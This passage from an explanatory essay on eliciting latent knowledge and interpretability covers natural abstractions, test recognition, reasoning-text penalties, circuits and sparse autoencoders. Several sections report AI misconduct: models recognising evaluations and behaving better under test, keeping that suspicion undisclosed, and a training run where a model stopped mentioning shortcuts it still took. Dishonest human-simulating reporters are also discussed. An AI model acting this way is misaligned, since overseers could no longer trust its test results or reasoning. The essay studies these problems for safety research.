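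Finally, people could compare answers across cases. Suppose two nearly identical break-ins both involve tampering, but the tampering is visible in only one. A human simulator would report tampering only in that one, which would look suspicious. But a more elaborate reporter could give whatever set of answers people would find consistent. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a strategy always exists and would sometimes take less computation than honest translation, though they describe their argument as far from conclusive.

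None of the five methods works in every conceivable case, but all of them could help in ordinary cases, as the reconstruction penalty did on division modulo 97. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that there is a solution that works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

### From checked cases to new ones

There is a more general argument that no method can guarantee correct answers from a narrow set of labels. Suppose a question has two possible meanings that agree on every checked case but disagree on a new one. A reporter that must never wrongly say "yes" can't say "yes" in the new case, because the labels fit both meanings.

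A second version assumes that a safe method exists. Its reporters never wrongly say "yes", and they always correctly say "yes" in at least one case that people haven't checked. We can add the new cases to the checked set and run the method again. If the list of cases is finite, repeating this would eventually settle all of them, including very strange ones.

The right label for a strange case depends on what people care about. If a machine replaced a diamond with its exact mirror image, the owner would not mind. If a surgical robot replaced every molecule in a dog with its mirror image, the dog would look healthy at first but then starve, because it could not digest ordinary food. Labels for ordinary dogs and diamonds don't contain this distinction, so it is hard to see how any method could learn it from them.

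The repetition is the weakest part of the argument. It can't create information, so if the method reaches the right answers, the original labels and the method's assumptions must already have determined them. With infinitely many cases, the checked set can also grow forever without including a meaningfully different case. For a text classifier, it could grow by adding documents with one extra blank space at the end, then two, then three. Errors can also accumulate. If each new label has a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that 1,000 of them are all right is about 37%.

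Classifiers learn to tell cats from dogs even though some other concept always fits the same photographs, so one might object that the argument proves too much. They succeed because their inductive bias favours suitable concepts and because people accept occasional errors. This is a reason to be less pessimistic about typical cases, but it isn't a guarantee. A reporter could also answer "unclear" in strange cases, and a planner could then choose only plans that get a clear "yes". This is a good reply if the reporter can recognise strange cases, which takes more than noticing that a change is missing from the training data. Moving a dog to another room may also be missing, and a useful reporter has to know that it is harmless.

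### The case for shared abstractions

Optimists think the structure of the world makes some concepts more natural to learn than others. According to John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, many different learners arrive at the same high-level summaries because only a little information about any part of the world matters far away from it. For example, a gas has an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room needs to know little more than its temperature and pressure.

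In 2025 Wentworth and David Lorell proved a result about when one learner's concepts must be available in another's. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of what both learners observe, such as measurements from opposite ends of a gas tank. A latent variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- Either part alone is enough to determine Λ.

If a gas is in equilibrium and we take a large set of measurements at each end, we can estimate its temperature accurately from either set. Once we know the temperature, the details at one end give us almost no further information about the details at the other.

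Suppose a second learner assigns the same probabilities to the observations but explains them with a different latent variable, M, and X₁ and X₂ are also independent given M. Then Λ must be a function of M. The second condition lets us write Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Since X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). But these are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant, so Λ has only one possible value once M is known. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other. Wentworth and Lorell also showed that the result is robust to small errors in the two conditions.

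This result is encouraging for ontology identification because it guarantees that a translation exists without assuming that the two learners work alike. It doesn't guarantee that the translation is simple, or that training on checked answers will find it. The result also requires that the second learner have a variable that makes the parts independent, and that its predictions match the first learner's. A person's predictions would often differ from an advanced predictor's, which is the reason for building the predictor.

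Some important facts may not be natural latents. Well-hidden tampering might leave its only trace in one damaged chip, so the other observations would not reveal it. In the sealed tank, temperature and pressure carry the same information, so we can't use the theorem to tell which one a learner has found.

Evidence for the hypothesis from large models is mixed. Vision and language models seem to share broad categories but organise the details differently. Christiano and colleagues thought models might become less comprehensible as they reached and surpassed human abilities. If so, agreement among today's models would be a poor guide to later ones.

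### When a model can recognise a test

Even if people can check every answer in a test, the model may behave differently elsewhere. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) uses the term "alignment verifiability problem" for the question of whether tests can establish a model's alignment.

Let θ be a hypothesis about what governs the model's behaviour, and let π_θ(a | h, z) be the probability that the model takes action a after the interaction h, given a clue z about whether it is in a test. Suppose that θ and θ′ give the same probabilities for every interaction and clue that can occur in the test, but different ones elsewhere. The probability of any test record is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's choices and the model's responses, averaged over the possible clues. These probabilities are all the same under θ and θ′, so both hypotheses predict the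 same test results, and more testing of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

The theorem nearly restates its assumptions, since it starts from two hypotheses that agree on the test. A finite test would leave some such pair even if the model could not detect that it was being tested. The clue that it is being tested matters because it gives the model a systematic way to behave well in tests and differently in use, so the untested behaviour may extend beyond a few rare inputs.

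Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. Guardrails always mark the bridge in the test, but only half the time in deployment. One agent avoids lava everywhere, and another takes risky shortcuts when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 episodes, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time in the test and 0.024% in deployment, while the second failed 0.008% of the time in the test and 48.4% in deployment.

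He also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output "refuse" when its instructions announced an evaluation and "comply" when they announced deployment. It did this perfectly on new questions, but when he reworded the announcements, only 15.9% of its 2,880 outputs were correct. Two-thirds contained neither label, and almost all the rest were "refuse", whichever setting the instructions described. The model had apparently learned particular phrases instead of the concept of an evaluation. The experiment shows that a model can have a conditional policy, but he trained this one to have it, and rewording the announcements was enough to disrupt it.

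The problem gets smaller if tests look more like real use. Let R be the setting, with tests and real use equally common, and let I(Z; R) be the mutual information between the setting and the clue, which measures how much the clue reveals. If the model can respond to the setting only through the clue, Santos-Grueiro shows that the probability of any kind of action can differ between the two settings by at most

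√(2 I(Z; R)).

Suppose a clue correctly identifies both tests and real use 55% of the time. The mutual information is then about 0.005, using natural logarithms, and the limit is 10 percentage points. If the clue is right 80% of the time, the limit is 62 points. Even a limit of 10 points would allow a rare disaster. Perfectly realistic tests would remove this gap, but they wouldn't help with the vault, where people mislabel the answer in the test too.

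Evidence about the model's internal computation could also distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same outputs. A known inductive bias could do the same if it rules out policies that switch between settings.

### How often models suspect a test

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in AISI's tests. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), concludes that many properties that help overseers catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

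Models don't always mention that they suspect they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes earlier AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%.

These figures don't measure how well the models can distinguish tests from real use. If a model also suspected a test in 96% of real conversations, its suspicion would carry no information about which setting it was in. To apply the limit above, evaluators would need to know how often the model wrongly suspects a test in ordinary use as well.

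A model's suspicion that it is being tested does not by itself show that it changes its behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) provides more direct evidence from experiments that altered this awareness. Removing it increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding it reduced such behaviour. Good results in a test that the model recognises may therefore overstate how well it will behave elsewhere. Apollo Research (2026) expects the problem to become harder to detect, because more capable models should be better at concealing what they have noticed.

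### Penalising what a model writes

An overseer who doesn't trust a model's answers might read its written reasoning instead. AISI notes that developers commonly have one AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning text. This works best if the text reflects what the model is doing, and training can make the text less faithful.

Google found an example by accident, which Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of avoiding the intended work, not a set of wrong concepts. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the run by the reasoning text would have overestimated the improvement.

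A model penalized for text that mentions shortcuts can improve its score by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. Similarly, an agent rewarded for a low reading on a temperature gauge can cool the gas or just the gauge. In both cases, the training signal measures a proxy for what matters, and the proxy can change while what matters stays the same.

Dragan and Popa give the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. One accidental run can't show how large the effect would be for other models or penalties. Leaving the text alone avoids rewarding the model for hiding shortcuts, but it doesn't make the text complete, since some shortcuts went unmentioned even at the lower figure. Developers can still penalise shortcuts they detect in the model's actions, for example by checking whether a program works on cases the model has not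 seen, but this only covers shortcuts that leave evidence outside the text.

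## Can looking inside the model settle what its concepts are?

An engineer who has a model's weights can record all its activations on any input. These activations are part of the computation that produces the model's answers and written reasoning, so the engineer can study the network that training produced instead of all the networks that would have fitted the data. Several incompatible descriptions can still fit that one network. Two engineers could agree on every number inside the gas alarm and disagree about whether one of its variables represents temperature.

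### Information that the model may not use

If a probe can read temperature from the alarm's activations, they contain that information, but the head may not use it. Similarly, the image classifiers with an appended picture style did not use the style. In a language model, the activations in one layer might accurately predict whether the model will refuse a request. But as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, an earlier layer could encode some other concept that affects both these activations and the refusal. Changing the activations might then have no effect on refusals.

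They use refusal to illustrate three levels of evidence, following a scheme by the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

| Evidence | Question | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Do the activations predict refusal? | A probe can read refusal from this layer | Whether the layer helps to produce refusals |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change has this effect on the tested prompts | Whether other parts could do the same, and whether the effect extends to new prompts |
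| Counterfactual | For one prompt that got a harmful answer, which change would have caused a refusal? | This change would have worked for this prompt | Whether it would work for any other prompt |

Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. That proportion partly reflects how the study interpreted common verbs such as "encodes".

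They also consider counterfactual claims very hard to verify. A network is easier to study than a patient in one respect, because an engineer can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and everything else the same. Finding out what the model would have done if it had represented the request as harmless is harder, because the engineer must first know which change in the activations amounts to representing it that way.

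### Editing activations

Editing a network's internal variables can separate hypotheses that ordinary inputs can't tell apart. Suppose the gas alarm computes one internal variable, u, from a thermal image and another, v, from a pressure gauge. In the sealed tank, u and v always rise and fall together, so the verdicts don't show which one the head uses. Engineers can run the network on a record of cold gas, replace u with its value from a record of hot gas, and leave v alone. A head that uses only u will sound the alarm, and a head that uses only v will stay silent.

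Showing the alarm a hot image with a low gauge reading would work too, but with text such inputs are hard to construct.

Different edits to the same neurons can suggest different roles for them. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested 12 selected neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other questions hardly changed the preference. These neurons had nearly the same values for every question, so they probably supplied a general signal that the model needed to answer any of them, rather than facts about particular cities, as the first edit alone might suggest.

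Edits can also put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use, where it may behave unusually. If adding a direction to the activations makes a model more polite, engineers can use it to control politeness, but the model's politeness may not normally depend on that direction. Joshi and colleagues warn that such a direction may also mix several concepts.

### Tens of thousands of explanations for one small network

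Researchers often try to explain a behaviour by finding a circuit, a small part of the network that can produce the behaviour by itself. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many such explanations pass the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every possible circuit in the network, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average, which gives more than 45,000 explanations in total.

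They also started from known algorithms and looked for them in the network. For example, XOR can be computed as "(a or b) and not (a and b)" or as "(a and not b) or (b and not a)". To test whether certain neurons carried out a step of an algorithm, they copied those neurons' activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checked whether the output changed exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms they tried passed perfectly, and together the two matched the network in 159 different ways. Even intervening on the network therefore did not single out one algorithm.

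One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation is a + b, where a and b are each 0 or 1. The neuron computes "a or b" if we count any value above 0 as "true", and "a and b" if we count only 2 as "true". Some of the disagreement may therefore come from forcing yes-or-no labels onto a neuron whose activation is a sum. Saying that the neuron adds its inputs would cover both interpretations.

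As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Additional tasks can therefore narrow down descriptions of a network as well as its concepts.

### Do the different explanations matter?

Researchers can't count every explanation in a large model, but they can check whether different circuits work differently. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". The circuits' connections differed between common and rare tokens, and even between repeated extractions under the same conditions. But connections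 found with one kind of token also helped with the others, and the researchers could swap internal activations between common and rare tokens. They concluded that the circuits carried out the same computation.

Their tests could detect real differences. When they trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, the circuits for the two rules differed in structure and function. But the tests did not cover individual features inside the models' components, where differences might remain. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also reports circuits that are not functionally interchangeable, so researchers cannot assume that the differences are harmless.

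Yavuz found something in between. He asked three language models questions that require two steps, such as one where the model must identify the main character of *The Lion King* (Simba) to reach the final answer (Scar). He then took a run where the model only had to name the main character and copied the activations of 12 selected neurons into the two-step run. This usually made the models prefer the intermediate answer to the correct one. Among the questions where this happened, two groups with no neurons in common could each produce the switch in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. This shows that the 12 neurons are not always a single indispensable unit, but the two groups may still have the same function.

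Some philosophers question whether a unique explanation should be the aim. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) compare networks with living things, which biologists can describe at the level of organs, cells or molecules. They argue that a description should be judged by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. This is a good reply when two descriptions differ only in their level of detail, but it is less helpful for the XOR network, because Méloux and colleagues compared explanations at the same level and for the same purpose. An overseer also needs to know what a model will do in new situations, where two explanations that fit all existing tests may make different predictions.

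Another response is to limit how complicated the translation between a network and an algorithm can be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, without such a limit and under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm. It also found a perfect match between an algorithm for a language task and language models with random weights. Those models had learned nothing, so the match must have come from the translation. Allowing only linear translations avoids this problem, but it can miss concepts that a network encodes nonlinearly. As training progressed, simpler translations were enough for a perfect match, so the complexity of the translation may itself be informative.

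*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes preferring explanations with shorter descriptions. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity alone is enough, since it did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features each time?

A sparse autoencoder describes each activation vector h as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary:

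h ≈ b + z₁e₁ + z₂e₂ + … + z_F e_F.

Here b is a fixed vector, the e's are the dictionary's directions, called features, and most of the z's are zero for any given input. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one concept. But the dictionary comes from training, so it may depend on the random seed.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared autoencoders from separate training runs. Two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Two with 33,000 features each, trained on a much smaller model, shared 42%. Across nine runs on the smaller model, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in no other run. Many of these unshared features had clear interpretations, so a feature that makes sense to a person may still be missing from another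 run.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found more agreement among 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2. On average, a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. The two studies used different models and dictionary sizes, and Paulo and Belrose defined a match more strictly. Both still allowed matches between directions up to about 45° apart, so a feature can "reappear" without being quite the same.

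The unstable features in GPT-2 mattered little on average. Removing them barely affected reconstruction of the activations or next-token prediction, and many of them responded to word fragments or punctuation. But they were active less often, and an average over ordinary text is weak evidence about a feature that matters only in rare, dangerous situations.

Stability did distinguish a trained network from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, although automatically written explanations of the features could still score well. But stability also depends on the method. One older type of autoencoder had almost no unstable features, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately.

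### When are the features unique?

In their framework for concept extraction, Squires and Ravikumar use a classic result to show when the activations determine the features. Suppose that every activation vector is exactly Gc, where the columns of G are the concepts' directions and c lists how active each concept is. At most s concepts are active at once, and all combinations of s concepts occur, with freely varying strengths. The features are then unique up to order and scale if

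spark(G) > 2s,

where the spark is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing two vectors, c and c′, that produce the same activation. If Gc = Gc′, then G(c − c′) = 0. Since c and c′ each have at most s non-zero entries, their difference has at most 2s. If c and c′ were different, some set of at most 2s columns of G would be linearly dependent, which the condition rules out. The activation therefore determines c once we know G. The rest of the proof shows that the activations also determine G, up to the order and scale of its columns.

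For example, suppose three concepts have directions that lie in a plane, with no two parallel. If only one concept is active at a time, the activations lie on three lines, which reveal the three directions. If two can be active together, the activations fill the plane, so there are no separate lines to reveal the directions. The spark is 3 in both cases, which is more than twice the number of concepts active at once in the first case but not in the second.

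This may explain some of the unstable features. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 100 features, eight of them active at a time. Twenty of the features lay in the same plane, and these had only about a 25% chance of reappearing from run to run, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. In GPT-2, the unstable features also spanned much the same space from run to run, although their individual directions changed.

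Ordinary sparse autoencoders don't enforce the condition on the spark, so they lack this guarantee. They also don't reconstruct activations exactly. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to training runs stopping at different local optima, which could happen even if the best solution were unique. Even a unique set of features would not show which features the model uses.

### Finding the concepts behind a behaviour

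A narrower aim is to find only the concepts that affect a particular behaviour. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues give the example of a language model that reads short biographies and judges whether each person earns a six-figure salary. It usually answers "yes" for doctors and "no" for painters. For middle-income occupations, it answers "yes" more often for men than for women. These patterns give four classes of behaviour, which depend on two concepts, occupation and gender.

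The method assumes that the concepts determine the class probabilities through a softmax, as in an ordinary classifier. This can fix the concepts up to a linear map and a shift. To separate the concepts, the method also assumes that for every concept there are two classes such that changing that concept alone can move some input from one class to the other. In the example, changing gender alone can move an input between the two medium-income classes, and changing occupation alone can move one from high to low income. Goyal and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, their method recovers the concepts up to order and scale without concept labels.

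In Goyal and colleagues' simulations with two or three concepts, the mean correlation between learned and true concepts was between 0.89 and 0.99, compared with 0.60 to 0.86 for methods without the second assumption. Those methods usually kept all the information about the concepts but mixed the concepts together. Goyal and colleagues also applied their method to a real language model's refusals, but could not verify the second assumption there. The training objective fits the model's activations without editing them, so showing that the model uses a recovered concept would take a further experiment.

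### What a few concept labels can add

If each coordinate already holds one concept, a person needs only a few labelled examples to find the right one. Suppose there are 768 yes-or-no coordinates, and the unrelated ones match the labels no more often than coin flips would. With 20 labels, the chance that at least one unrelated coordinate matches them all, or reverses them all, is about 0.15%. With the same 20 labels and a dictionary of 131,000 features, we would expect 0.25 false matches, so 30 labels would be safer. Real features are often related to each other, so the examples should include cases in which similar concepts differ.

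A probe trained on labels can also recover a concept from a linear mixture, but it usually needs more labels to do so. A probe with 768 weights can fit any labels on up to 768 examples, as long as their representations are linearly independent. A perfect fit to 20 such examples is therefore no evidence that the concept is there, and researchers have to test the probe on new examples.

No number of labels can separate two concepts that the model has merged. For example, we can't recover temperature t or pressure p from t + p alone. Some of the models trained on the parity of two digits seemed to keep only whether each digit was odd or even. If a model does this, a 3 and a 7 have the same representation, so no probe can tell them apart. If all digits are equally common, the best probe would name the right digit only one time in five.

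An earlier layer may still contain the distinction, but a flexible probe there can learn to recognise digits by itself, so its success would be weak evidence about the model's own concepts. If a linear probe fails to find the concept, that is also inconclusive, because the model may encode it nonlinearly.

Labels can also be ambiguous because two concepts always vary together in the data. Joshi and colleagues give the example of text in which sentiment and topic always change at the same time. Labels for "hot" have the same problem in the sealed tank, although one record from a tank with an open valve could solve it. People cannot provide an example that separates the two concepts for the diamond in the vault when the fake is perfect. If engineers found one feature for "the diamond is safe" and another for "the diamond looks safe", they could edit each to see which one affects the system's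 choices, but they would still need another way to tell which feature was which.
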